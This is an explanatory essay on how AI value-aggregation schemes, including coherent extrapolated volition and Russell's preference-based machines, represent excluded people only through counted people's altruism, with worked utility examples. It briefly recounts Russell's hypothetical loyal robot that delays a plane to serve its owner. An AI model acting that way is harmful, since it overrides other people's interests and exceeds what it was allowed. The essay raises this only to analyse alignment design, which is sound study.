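# Representing people only through others' altruistic preferences in AI value aggregation

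## What is representation through other people's concern?

An AI system that acts for many people needs a rule for value aggregation, the step that combines their separate wishes into one standard it can act on. Any such rule covers some set of individuals, such as all living adults, and leaves out everyone else. People outside the set may still influence the result because people inside it care about them. For example, if the system counts a mother but not her son, her wishes for him can still affect what it does. Indirect representation means that a person's only influence comes through someone else's concern. Some proposals for AI rely on it to protect the people they leave out.

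Suppose an AI manages a small town's budget and can fund either a clinic or a road this year. It adds up the preferences of two residents, A and B, and picks the project with the higher total. The choice will also affect a third person, E, whose own preferences are not counted. A loves E, while B has never thought about E. The figures below show how well each project would serve each person's own life.

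| | Clinic | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 0 |

A and B have standing, but E does not. Having standing means that the AI includes a person's values or interests directly in the sum. The figures are private utilities, which exclude a person's feelings about how others fare. On A's and B's private utilities alone, the road wins by 9 to 4, and the AI does not count E's ten points.

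But A does care how E fares. Suppose A values each point of E's private utility at 0.8 of a point of A's own. A's total utility, meaning private utility plus whatever A gains or loses through concern for others, is then 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 for the clinic and 4 for the road. B's stays at 2 and 5. If the AI adds total utilities instead of private ones, the clinic wins by 12 to 9, so E gets the clinic despite not being on the AI's list.

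Economists have more than one way of formalizing this. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, defines person i's total utility as a function of everyone's private utilities, Uᵢ = Uᵢ(v₁, …, vₙ), which rises with i's own private utility vᵢ and never falls when someone else's rises. This rules out spite, and A's concern follows E's own view of how E's life is going. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, splits a person's utility into a part that depends on what happens to them and a part that depends on what happens to everyone else. In Mori's version, A can want something for E that E does not want. The two parts can be separated only if people do not care how their own outcome relates to other people's. Mori gives school choice as an exception, since a pupil may like a school because of who else will be there, and the private part then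 cannot be separated from the rest.

### Three arrangements

A place on the AI's list would also have won E the clinic, by 14 to 9. That is direct standing.

Proxy representation suits someone who has a claim of their own but cannot state a preference, such as an infant or a person not yet born. The AI gives E a weight, and another person or system reports what E would want. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this measurement by proxy and compares it to an absent voter sending a trusted associate to cast the vote. The proxy may well be A, who then reports E's preferences separately from A's own. The AI gives that report E's full weight, regardless of how much A cares about E.

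Under indirect representation there is no entry for E at all. There is only A's entry, which happens to have E in it.

Having a proxy is different from having someone who cares, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases A talks and E is silent. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) list several ways that analysts who total a policy's gains and losses can give a person standing. The analyst can let the person take part in the decision, count their preferences, count their welfare if they cannot express preferences, or leave them to "representation by others whom they do not choose". That last phrase could describe a legal guardian, who passes on a claim that belongs to E, or a fond uncle, who has only his own claim and uses part of it to benefit E.

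Cost-benefit analysis also offers a real proposal for indirect representation. American agencies weighing climate rules traditionally counted harm to US residents only, so they valued a death abroad at zero. Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, proposed adding what US residents would pay to prevent foreign deaths and save foreign towns, while still excluding the foreigners' own valuations. Dana argues that the method is meant to be neutral about preferences. Analysts count fancy sneakers and gigantic cars because people pay for them, whatever anyone thinks of their taste, so they should also count willingness to pay for foreign lives. This seems right as an argument against valuing those deaths at zero, but it means that foreign lives are counted in the same way as sneakers, as something Americans would pay for.

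*Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) separates the decision about which people have standing from the decision about which of their preferences do. Dana's proposal combines the two. Once the AI has left E out, the outcome depends on how it treats A's preferences. If the AI counts A but excludes A's preferences about what other people get (which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences), it is again using only private utilities, so the road wins and E has no influence.

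### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Someone had to decide that the town's AI would consult A and B and add up what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts that writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values) usually defend this kind of adding up with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each individual chooses consistently among risks, the AI does too, and the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does, then the AI's ranking must amount to a weighted sum of individual utilities. But "everybody" here means everybody on the list of people the AI consults, and the theorem doesn't determine who belongs on it. Mori points out that Harsanyi also left the weights open.

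Baum divides the design of any such process into three decisions: whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum had used much the same scheme in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* (2009) to show that economists who say they only describe how society values the future have already made ethical judgments about who counts as part of society. The later paper applies the scheme to AI, including coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer.

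For example, if a self-driving car learns its driving style from its occupants, they have standing, but the people who breathe its exhaust do not. Baum cites a study in which programming alone changed energy efficiency per mile by 13 percent, which adds up across the world's cars.

Measurement matters to E because, under indirect representation, the designer has to measure somebody else's feelings about E. Baum mentions a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from minus 6 percent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Much of the spread seems to come from the researchers' procedures, so an AI could conclude that people care a great deal about the future, or not at all, depending on how it asked.

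Analysts can leave out people's concern for others because it is hard to measure. In *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals’ Time Preferences*, Long, Zerbe and Davis consider a case where only living citizens have standing. Their formula includes what citizens would pay today for outcomes after their own deaths, which can reflect altruism towards future people. But there is hardly any data on this, so they expect that in practice an analyst would assume citizens place no value on a project after they die. That assumption removes the only influence available to people born after all of today's citizens have died.

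Suppose the town voted instead of adding utilities. A votes for the clinic and B for the road, so the vote is tied. Once A's concern has decided A's vote, the result is the same whether the clinic is worth ten points to E or a thousand.

Baum's main argument, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), is that the designers must make all three decisions before the process runs, because until then there is no process to make them. A democracy can vote on who gets to vote, but somebody has to cast the ballots in that vote. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the right to vote when men voted to give it to them. Until then, women could influence the count itself only through men. Baum calls the problem circular because society's combined values cannot determine who belongs to society when those values depend on who belongs. Baum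 adds that several rules of standing are ethically defensible, so a designer can look for one that delivers the outcome they already wanted and then defend it on principle.

E could be added to the list only if A and B wanted it. They might want it once they thought about it, just as men did extend the vote. Baum accepts that a process can address questions of standing. But if A and B did not want the change, E could not object within the process, and whoever drew up the first list would have settled the matter.

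### Weight, accuracy and security

How well A's concern substitutes for a place on the list depends partly on its strength. E got the clinic because A's concern was strong, at 0.8. If it were 0.3, A's total utility for the clinic would fall to 5, the sums would be 7 for the clinic and 9 for the road, and the town would build the road. The break-even point is 0.5. The test of weight is whether E has as much influence as E would have if the AI counted E directly. Strictly, even 0.8 fails this test, though it is enough to swing the decision in this case.

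Dana's study shows how uncertain estimates of people's concern for foreigners can be. One estimate, based on American spending on foreign aid, is that US taxpayers value a foreign life at an eighth of an American one. Dana's own internet surveys suggested that respondents valued the two about equally, with perhaps a slight preference for American and European lives, though Dana concedes that the answers do not prove people would pay the same amounts. Even at an eighth, foreign deaths from unchecked climate change would outweigh American ones in the total, because Dana expects more than eight foreigners to die for every American. Each foreigner would still have only an eighth of an American's influence.

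Accuracy is about the direction of the influence, that is, whether it favors what E would want. Suppose E would want the clinic, but A, who loves E, distrusts its doctors and wants E to stay away from them. A's concern then counts against the clinic, and it counts more the more A loves E. A proxy could misjudge E too, but a proxy's job is to report what E wants, so other people can check whether the report is right. If A is only expressing A's own preference, the AI has measured that preference correctly and there is no error for anyone to find.

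Another consideration is security, meaning whether E's influence survives a change in A's feelings. If A and E quarrel and the 0.8 drops to zero, the road wins by 9 to 4, even though E needs the clinic as much as before. With standing, or with a weight of its own and a proxy to speak for it, E could keep that weight after a quarrel with A.

A's death would have the same effect as the quarrel if the AI counts only the living. As a larger-scale example, Baum writes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on future generations than other populations do. Genocide left far fewer Indigenous people, so a system that combines the values of everyone now alive may give future generations less weight than it otherwise would have. Nobody can say how much less, as Baum more or less admits, because imported disease also killed a great many people. But whatever the amount, when people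 who care about others die, those others lose their representation as well.

### The usual candidates

The people whom designers most often leave out are children, future people, outsiders and the dead, and they do not all have an A.

Children usually have people who care about them. About a quarter of all living humans are under 15, and Baum thinks that excluding them may not make a huge difference so long as their parents have standing, because parents invest so heavily in their children's success. But Baum also notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people, so leaving children out could skew an AI's values. Parents' concern may give children plenty of weight without representing any of the children's own opinions.

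Baum considers future generations at greater risk, since people tend to value them less than the present generation and there could be so many of them. According to a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), aligning AI with living people's preferences can produce concern for future people if the living care about them, but this concern probably weakens as the future people become more distant.

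Outsiders are the people outside the boundary the designer draws. They may be foreigners in a national scheme, undocumented residents, or the public when a company builds a system for its own ends. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) finds the most consequential misalignment in cases of the last kind, where an algorithm pursues profit at the public's expense. How well other people's concern protects outsiders depends a good deal on familiarity. Dana suggests that Americans might pay a great deal to prevent losses in Britain and Ireland alone, given the historic ties, and that many Americans don't hear of every foreign famine, heat wave and flood.

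A rule that counts only the living excludes the dead, even though, unlike future people, they had actual preferences and often wrote them down. Long and colleagues would in principle count what a living citizen wants to happen after death. Under a rule that counts only the living, those wishes stop counting when the citizen dies, unless a survivor shares them.

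## Whom do AI value-aggregation proposals count, and why leave anyone out?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known plan for giving a very powerful AI everyone's values. The AI would idealize and combine the wishes of every human alive when the process starts, and no one else. This group is called the extrapolation base. A dead person, a future person or a chimpanzee affects the result only if the people in the base, in their idealized form, want that.

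### How CEV works

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV does the same with everyone's wishes about the future. The AI starts from a model of each person's mind and works out what that person would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B, and if they had thought for longer or more cleverly.

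Then the AI accounts for the kind of person each of them wishes they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but the AI can see that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and without the hatred he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, because people change their minds by living and arguing with one another, the AI models them growing up together rather than in isolation.

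Each step can take the result further from anything the real Fred would recognize. Yudkowsky calls this "distance" and wants the AI to track it, along with "spread" (how unpredictable the idealized wish is) and "muddle" (how much it contradicts itself).

Arbital's later reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the idealizing to knowing more, considering more arguments, and having better self-knowledge and some extra self-control. It also warns against trying CEV on the first advanced AI because the target is so complicated.

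Once the AI has idealized everyone, it looks for agreement. In the 2004 version, wishes cohere when many people's idealized wishes strongly agree and nobody strongly disagrees. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. It also takes less agreement to stop something than to bring it about. Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky demoted them to something the process might adopt later, since a constant need for compromise could make it too hard to replace whatever the programmers had written first. Arbital has a simpler test, under which the AI acts to the extent that most existing humans would want the same thing. The AI would therefore keep people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but would leave pizza toppings alone,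 since people would still disagree about them.

This matters to someone like E, who got the clinic because the town's AI added up total utilities. If the AI acts only on agreement, it may have no mandate to build either the clinic or the road. E then gets nothing from A's concern, unless B would come to support the clinic after learning more. Under the 2004 rules, A would have had a better chance of protecting E from something terrible than of getting E a clinic.

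The base is only a starting point, because CEV first works out what process people would want in its place. Yudkowsky would start with the living and "let the majority volition choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in the next round. The majority could also remove people, and Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80 percent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He still declines to write a bill of rights into the starting process, because then the programmers would be deciding for everyone. The main safeguard is an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge," also a living person, who looks at the outcome and can refuse it.

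### Who is on the list

Arbital explicitly includes very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and, if revival is really possible, cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death in the hope of being revived).

Infants are a harder case than this suggests. Yudkowsky worries that if the AI extrapolated a six-month-old's mind alone, it might find no wish to grow into an adult. The infant doesn't know of that plan, which exists in its genes and its parents. He raises the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call a rescue. His answer is to combine everybody's wishes, so that the large majority who want infants to become adults can keep them on course. So although infants have standing in CEV, what most people would regard as their most basic interest may have to come from adults' wishes, which is close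 to indirect representation.

Arbital leaves out the dead, other mammals, and any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. It also leaves out future people, but only because it specifies "existing humans", and it gives no argument about them in particular.

It is strange that CEV counts only living people, because future people are a large part of why anyone would want it. Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they'd had to program a superintelligence without dooming later generations. If they had written in their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. CEV is supposed to be the better answer, but a Greek CEV would have counted only the people alive at the time, and everyone born since would have depended on what those people would have wanted after learning more. Yudkowsky gives a brief reason for this, though it is more a statement of the position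 than an argument for it. He writes that there may be trillions of future lives or far more, but the living "carry the seed complexity" from which the future will grow, and at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs.

A reader commenting on Arbital gives several other answers that people might defend. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, and another for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence. Someone old-fashioned might want to count every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count the people who would have been born in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these proposals is natural enough to make supporters of the others give up.

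### Why stop at the living?

Arbital defends the boundary mainly by discussing mammals. It argues that the designers could be wrong that mammals matter morally, and that giving mammals votes might make the mistake permanent. It also argues that if mammals do matter, idealized humans will realize this and act for them. That is a large assumption and needs separate examination.

We might also regret including mammals' idealized wishes. For example, the animals could outvote the humans and choose a world where they become "God-Emperors" ruling over other, suffering animals. Someone can care about a creature's welfare without wanting to give it a say in how the universe is run. Most parents take roughly this view of a toddler, although CEV does count toddlers.

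Arbital points out that both arguments prove too much, because the people who pay for the project could use them to leave out everybody else. They could argue that including the rest of humanity might be a mistake, and that if so, their own idealized wishes would be the safer guide. They could also argue that a stranger's idealized wishes, like a wolf's, might contain "some spectacular horror."

In this defense, the reason for separating humans from other mammals is political. Unlike other mammals, living people can sponsor the project, permit it or turn against it, and they may be angry if someone seizes the future without consulting them. "Everyone alive gets a vote" is also a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to.

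The dead are a better test of this argument, since their wishes would be much less alien than a wolf's. They are also left out, even those who contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good. Arbital's reason is that they can't object. If the physicist Leo Szilard doesn't get a vote, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can still choose to include him if they think it would be nice or just.

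Future people's strange wishes and their inability to complain are both weak reasons for leaving them out. Yudkowsky expects their way of life to horrify us, but suggests that this may not justify giving the past a veto. He imagines an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A designer in 1800 who left out later generations for fear of their values would have excluded people who were right about interracial marriage. Future people can't complain yet, and by the time they can, the AI will already be running and it may be too late.

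### Counting whoever can make trouble

Some defenders of CEV go further and say that the list of those counted has nothing to do with moral status, so leaving out an animal is not a judgment about its worth. On their view, the list contains the people the designers have to cooperate with, and whatever those people care about is counted through their preferences. The practical case for this is quite strong. If one group will join only if the AI counts animals, another only if it counts their ancestors, and a third only if it counts future generations, they may not reach any agreement, and the most powerful will do as they like.

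Yudkowsky suggests a way for rivals to agree on whom an AI should count. Each may advise the programmers but must remove their own name from the advice, so Dennis, his example of someone who wants to own the world, can't recommend himself. Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers and an atheist American programmer advising each other. Neither can persuade the other to count only the adviser's side, so each recommends counting the whole world. This is a clever argument for including many people, but it only covers those who are around to give advice.

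If the need for cooperation decided who was on the list, the list would be different. The commenter on Arbital observes that the natural way to avoid conflict is to give each individual enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal votes would instead greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose cooperation matters most. A real bargain would presumably give them large shares and give an infant nothing. It would also leave out an uncontacted tribe, which can hardly withdraw support from a project it doesn't know about.

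So Arbital needs other reasons for including powerless living people, and gives four:

- Ignoring them would make the designers more of a "jerk" than ignoring the powerless dead would.
- They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offense if the AI left them out.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple.

The best of these reasons for counting children seems to be that they will be present in the future, but it supports counting future people just as well. A child born a year after the process starts will live with the results for about as long as a newborn who was included, and for far longer than a 95-year-old who has a full vote. The point about relatives makes a child's place on the list depend on how other people feel about the child, so an orphan would have a weaker case. Having standing ought to remove that kind of dependence.

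The appeal to not being a jerk rests on intuition, and Arbital compares the powerless living only with the dead. Many people would also find it fairly jerkish to ignore everyone who will be born next year. The remaining argument is simplicity. A simple boundary is valuable when billions of people have to accept it, and "everyone alive" may well be the best one they could be persuaded to accept. But a boundary chosen to secure agreement gives no reason to think that the people outside it have weaker claims than the people inside.

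### An extra vote for contributors

Arbital also describes a reason not to fully trust the living, which it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. It supposes that 90 percent of humanity, even when idealized, would happily let people create artificial persons and keep them as slaves, as long as they themselves were among the slave owners. The slaves would have no vote because they don't exist yet.

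The proposed remedy is to let the people who contributed to the project check the result. The AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes, then extrapolates the contributors' wishes, weighted by how much each contributed, to determine only whether the general result is too horrible to allow. If the contributors reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time discarding the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if those people had unchecked power. The contributors vote on that result too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

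This would give the artificial persons a second chance at protection, but they would still have no vote and would depend on the concern of the contributors as well as the general public. The contributors get a veto that nobody else has, which Arbital justifies by saying "Our own power may not be used against us". The veto may be reasonable, but it means that everyone alive no longer has an equal vote.

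### Russell and the animals

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell draws a similar boundary for different reasons. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they are initially uncertain about and learn from people's behavior. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. Russell notes that CEV is broadly similar, though his machines don't seek a single ideal set of preferences. They could learn a separate model for each of the roughly eight billion people on Earth, and would start with the simple approach of treating everyone equally.

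Russell's proposal doesn't model animals' preferences separately. He argues that human preferences can and do include the well-being of animals. Adding the animals' own preferences would amount to saying that "humans should build machines that care more about animals than humans do", which he considers a difficult position to sustain. He also argues that much of the harm to animals comes from human short-sightedness, which better machines would help to correct, and that the machines will adapt if people come to care more about animals.

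In a note, Russell adds that weighting animals by how much people care about them would give the same result as counting only humans. He also says that giving every animal equal weight would be catastrophic, since Antarctic krill outnumber humans fifty thousand to one. Both points are fair, but many other weightings lie between those two. For example, a designer could give a chimpanzee a tenth of a human's weight and a krill none.

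Russell is much less willing to rely on other people's concern when those left out are human. He considers a "loyal" robot, Robbie, that attends only to its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her wedding anniversary and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cared enough about others, Robbie would never do this. If she doesn't care, only the law constrains Robbie, and it will find loopholes. Russell concludes that it is hard to make a loyal AI work unless it also considers other humans' preferences.

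Everyone except Harriet is in E's position here, and Russell finds that unacceptable. It is hard to see why the same arrangement becomes acceptable when it counts eight billion people and leaves out animals. Perhaps the larger number helps, since a great many of those people love animals, while Harriet may be selfish. But Harriet could make Russell's own complaint, that a robot which counts the secretary-general cares more about strangers than she does.

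One can also coherently want a machine to give others more weight than one's own feelings would. For example, a juror may dislike the defendant and still want the trial to be fair.

Russell does see that Harriet might object. In another scene, she comes home hungry and Robbie leaves to help people in Somalia, whose need is more urgent. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to how much she paid. That loyalty already departs from equal treatment of everyone alive, and it disadvantages people who can't afford a robot.

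Russell treats future people differently from animals. He considers how to take account of the possibly vast number of people not yet born to be perhaps the most important caveat to treating everyone equally, and he leaves the question open in the book. In a note, he considers machines built in 2019 and still running in 2099. If the people of 2099 think it over and want to override the preferences that the people of 2019 built in, Russell thinks it reasonable that they should be able to, because they and their descendants have to live with the consequences. This would make future people's preferences count once they are alive, but it can't help them with anything irreversible that happens before then.

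### Whose preferences leave evidence

Whether someone is on Russell's list is separate from whether a machine can find their preferences. Russell expects the evidence to come from cameras, keyboards and touch screens, and from books, films and broadcasts. A machine could learn something about what humans want even from Sumerian and Egyptian records of people trading copper for barley. So the dead could supply a good part of the evidence without being counted. Members of an uncontacted tribe are counted among the eight billion but supply little of this evidence.

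Infants give plenty of evidence of what they want, but mostly about immediate needs such as milk and sleep. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults and probably absorb many of them from the people around them. That raises the problem of whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. For most adults the two may want fairly similar things, but a machine that served only a baby's present wishes would not account for the preferences the baby later acquires.

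Future people have made no choices. Russell allows that a hypothetical choice may reveal a preference, so a machine could try to predict what someone born in 2100 would choose. But it would have to base its prediction on people who have already lived.

### Altruism, malice and envy in the sum

Russell also works out what happens when a machine adds up the utilities of people who have feelings about one another. In Russell's notation, Alice's own well-being is w_A and Bob's is w_B. C_AB is a "caring factor" that measures how much Alice cares about Bob, and C_BA measures how much he cares about her. Their total utilities are:

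U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A

Adding Alice's and Bob's utilities gives (1 + C_BA) w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B. If Bob cares about Alice at 0.5 and she doesn't care about him, her well-being counts for 1.5 and his for 1. The machine will tend to leave Bob with less than Alice because he cares more about her than she does about him. Russell accepts this because, in the model, Bob is content with the outcome and would resist having resources moved back to him. This may seem more realistic if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. There is a separate dispute about whether a machine should count concern for others this way at all. If someone has no standing, the 1 drops out of the weight on their well-being, which then counts only to the extent that other people care about them.

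Those factors can be negative. Suppose B comes to dislike E and loses half a point for every point E gains. B's total utility for the clinic falls from 2 to minus 3. The clinic's total is now 7 against the road's 9, so the town builds the road, even though A loves E as much as before. If E had standing, E's own ten points would raise the clinic's total to 17, and the town would build the clinic instead.

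Russell would give malice little or no weight, following Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. Once B's dislike is removed, E gets the clinic back. The designer has then protected E by choosing which of B's feelings to count, a substantial decision to make on behalf of someone whose own preferences aren't counted.

Envy and pride are harder to remove. Russell writes E_AB for Alice's envy of Bob and P_AB for her pride in being better off than he is, and both depend on the gap between them. Her utility becomes:

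U_A = (1 + E_AB + P_AB) w_A + (C_AB − E_AB − P_AB) w_B

Suppose Alice's caring for Bob has a weight of 0.6, and her envy and pride each have a weight of 0.3. The envy and pride cancel out the caring, so in this model she makes the same choices as someone who doesn't care about Bob at all. To ignore her envy and pride but keep her kindness, a machine would need to know the 0.6, which her choices don't reveal. Russell concedes that it may be hard to tell these feelings apart, and worries that removing pride could damage people's self-respect.

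The difficulty probably matters most for outsiders. Russell mentions research suggesting that people's self-esteem depends partly on how their group ranks against others, including other nations. If so, the desire to outrank other nations may cancel out some of the concern that citizens feel for foreigners. In 2022, Russell still listed as open research problems the preferences of evil individuals and the value people place on having more of a good than their neighbors.

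## How much weight does a person get through other people's concern?

Russell's sum for Alice and Bob extends to any number of people. Let person i's total utility be

U_i = v_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here v_i is i's private utility, the sum runs over everybody else, and a_ij is how much i cares about person j, such as A's 0.8 for E. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) calls this kind of sum a natural way to model concern for others. The paper also allows the people someone's actions affect to differ from the people they care about, as when a driver's exhaust harms strangers.

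When we add total utilities, as we did for Alice and Bob, a counted person's weight is 1 plus the concern they receive from other counted people, while an uncounted person's weight is only the concern they receive from counted people. The table shows the weights for people with two carers, each caring at 0.5, and for people with none.

| | Two carers | No carers |
|---|---|---|
| Counted adult | 2 | 1 |
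| Uncounted child | 1 | 0 |

Leaving a person out lowers their weight by exactly 1 in either column, which is half of the loved adult's weight and all of the friendless adult's. An uncounted child with two loving parents has the same weight as a counted adult with no friends, which may not seem too bad for the child. But an uncounted orphan has a weight of zero, so the AI would ignore the orphan's need for a clinic, however great it was.

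The child's own feelings aren't counted either. If the child loves the orphan, that adds nothing to the orphan's weight, because the child's total utility isn't in the sum.

### Many people who each care a little

The concern of two carers is enough to give a child enough weight, but most of the people a designer leaves out are strangers to most of the people counted. Perhaps slight concern from a very large number of people could make up for the lack of close carers.

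Suppose the AI counts 1,000 people, and each of them cares 0.01 times as much about every other person, counted or not, as about themselves. A counted person's weight is then 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. An uncounted person's weight is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is 91 percent of a counted person's. With eight billion counted people who each care a millionth as much about every other person as about themselves, the weights are about 8,001 and 8,000. If concern worked this way, it would hardly matter whom the designers chose to count.

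However, the small numbers imply that people are extremely generous. If there are also 1,000 uncounted people, each counted person gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,999 others, for a total of 19.99, compared with 1 for themselves. They would accept losing 19 points so that everyone else could gain one point each. With 9,000 uncounted people, the total would rise to 99.99. The model assumes that a person's total concern grows in proportion to the number of other people.

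There is some evidence that people care much less about those who live farther away. Bergstrom cites a survey in which Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a hazard. On average, they would pay about five times as much to protect everyone in North Carolina as to protect only themselves, and about six times as much to protect everyone in the United States. Protecting everyone outside the state therefore added only about as much as respondents would pay for their own safety, even though the country has more than thirty times as many people as the state. Per person, respondents showed less than a hundredth as much concern for people outside the state as for other North Carolinians.

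These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the respondents may not have thought much about population figures. They may also care more about people nearby. Either way, an AI that used such answers would measure much less concern per person for larger groups.

### One unit of influence each

The alternative is to treat concern as a share of a fixed total. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) requires the weights that each person gives to everyone, including themselves, to sum to one. The paper compares this to a voter who implicitly "delegates" part of their vote to their neighbors. A mother who gives 0.4 to her son then has only 0.6 left for herself.

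Suppose again that the AI counts 1,000 people. Each of them keeps half of their unit and spreads the other half evenly over everyone else, counted or not. The weights now depend heavily on how many people the AI leaves out.

| People left out | Weight of a counted person | Weight of an uncounted person | Uncounted people's share of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 9,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 45% |
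| 99,000 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 49.5% |

An uncounted person has a third of a counted person's influence in the top row, an eleventh in the middle row and about a hundredth in the bottom row. The counted people are equally generous in every row, but their generosity is divided among more people. As a group, the uncounted people hold nearly half of the influence, so they would do fairly well on any question where they all need the same thing, but an uncounted person with an unusual need would do badly.

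Ordinary generosity never completely closes the gap between people who are counted and people who aren't. Suppose Nora is counted and Tom isn't. Everyone spreads their concern for others evenly, so each counted person other than Nora gives the same amount to Nora as to Tom. The difference between their weights therefore comes entirely from Nora, who keeps a share s for herself and gives Tom the share e that she gives to each other person. Her weight exceeds his by s − e, which is zero only if counted people give themselves no more than they give anyone else. In a population of 2,000, each of them would have to keep one two-thousandth of their unit, and people that impartial would presumably have chosen to count Tom as well.

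The proof doesn't depend on the weights summing to one, so it also applies to the 1,000 people who cared 0.01 about everyone else. The gap there was 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which looked small only because Nora and Tom each received ten points of concern besides.

In practice, concern isn't evenly spread, so some uncounted people get more weight than the proof might suggest. If two parents each give their child 0.4 units of weight, the child has 0.8, which is more than a friendless adult who keeps only half a unit. But the total is fixed, so the child's share leaves less for others.

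The choice of scale can change which option wins. In the town that had to choose between a clinic and a road, suppose A's concern for E is 0.6. A's total utility is then 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 for the clinic and 4 for the road. Adding B's 2 and 5, the clinic wins by 10 to 9. Giving A one unit of influence, like B, means dividing A's figures by 1.6. A then contributes 5 for the clinic and 2.5 for the road, and the road wins by 7.5 to 7. A's concern for E is the same in both calculations, but the level needed for the clinic to win has risen from 0.5 to about 0.71.

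If each person is limited to one unit of influence, E's influence comes out of A's, while B, who has never thought about E, keeps a full unit. Without that limit, A keeps a full unit and gets another 0.6 to use for E, so a parent of six could have several times the influence of someone with no family. There are reasonable objections to both rules.

The AI can't infer the scale of A's utilities from A's behavior. If it divides them all by 1.6, A still prefers the same things by the same relative amounts and makes the same choices. *Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2016) can therefore set everyone's weight on their own private utility at 1 without affecting its analysis of who will give money to whom. The scale does matter when utilities are added together, so a designer who adds them has to pick one.

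The outcome may get worse even when concern brings an uncounted person's weight closer to what it should be. Suppose E and F are both uncounted, and each has a weight of 0.2 but ought to have a weight of 1. A project would give E 3 points and cost F 5. The AI rightly rejects it, since the gain counts for 0.6 and the loss for 1. Then people grow fonder of E, whose weight rises to 0.9. The gain now counts for 2.7 and the loss still counts for 1, so the AI approves a project that does more harm than good. In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prove a more general result about policies that affect several generations. Except in restrictive special cases, moving the weights towards the warranted ones does not necessarily improve matters. They would rather use the warranted weights and allow for people's limited altruism by setting a minimum level of utility for some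 people.

### Caring about what other people care about

So far, A has cared only about how E's own life goes. Someone who loves E might also want E to be happy about how other people's lives go, and so want things for those people for E's sake. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) compares the two kinds of concern. In both of its models, w_jk is the share of j's unit that goes to person k, and w_jj is the share j keeps.

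In the local model, people care about each other's private utility:

u_j = w_jj v_j + Σ_k w_jk v_k

One example is a parent at a family film night who mostly wants a film the children will enjoy. A person's weight is the sum of the shares that everyone gives them, including the share they keep for themselves.

In the global model, people care about each other's total utility, which already includes the others' concern for people further along:

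u_j = w_jj v_j + Σ_k w_jk u_k

For example, a voter may slightly prefer one candidate but want the other to win because the neighbors, and the neighbors' neighbors, strongly prefer that one. Everyone's utility depends on everyone else's, so the AI has to solve all the equations together. One way to picture the solution is that each person starts with one unit of influence, keeps their share and passes on the rest. Each recipient does the same with what they receive, until almost nothing is left to pass on. A person's weight is the total they have kept.

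Salehi-Abari and colleagues work through a network of four people.

| Person | Keeps | Passes on | Local weight | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
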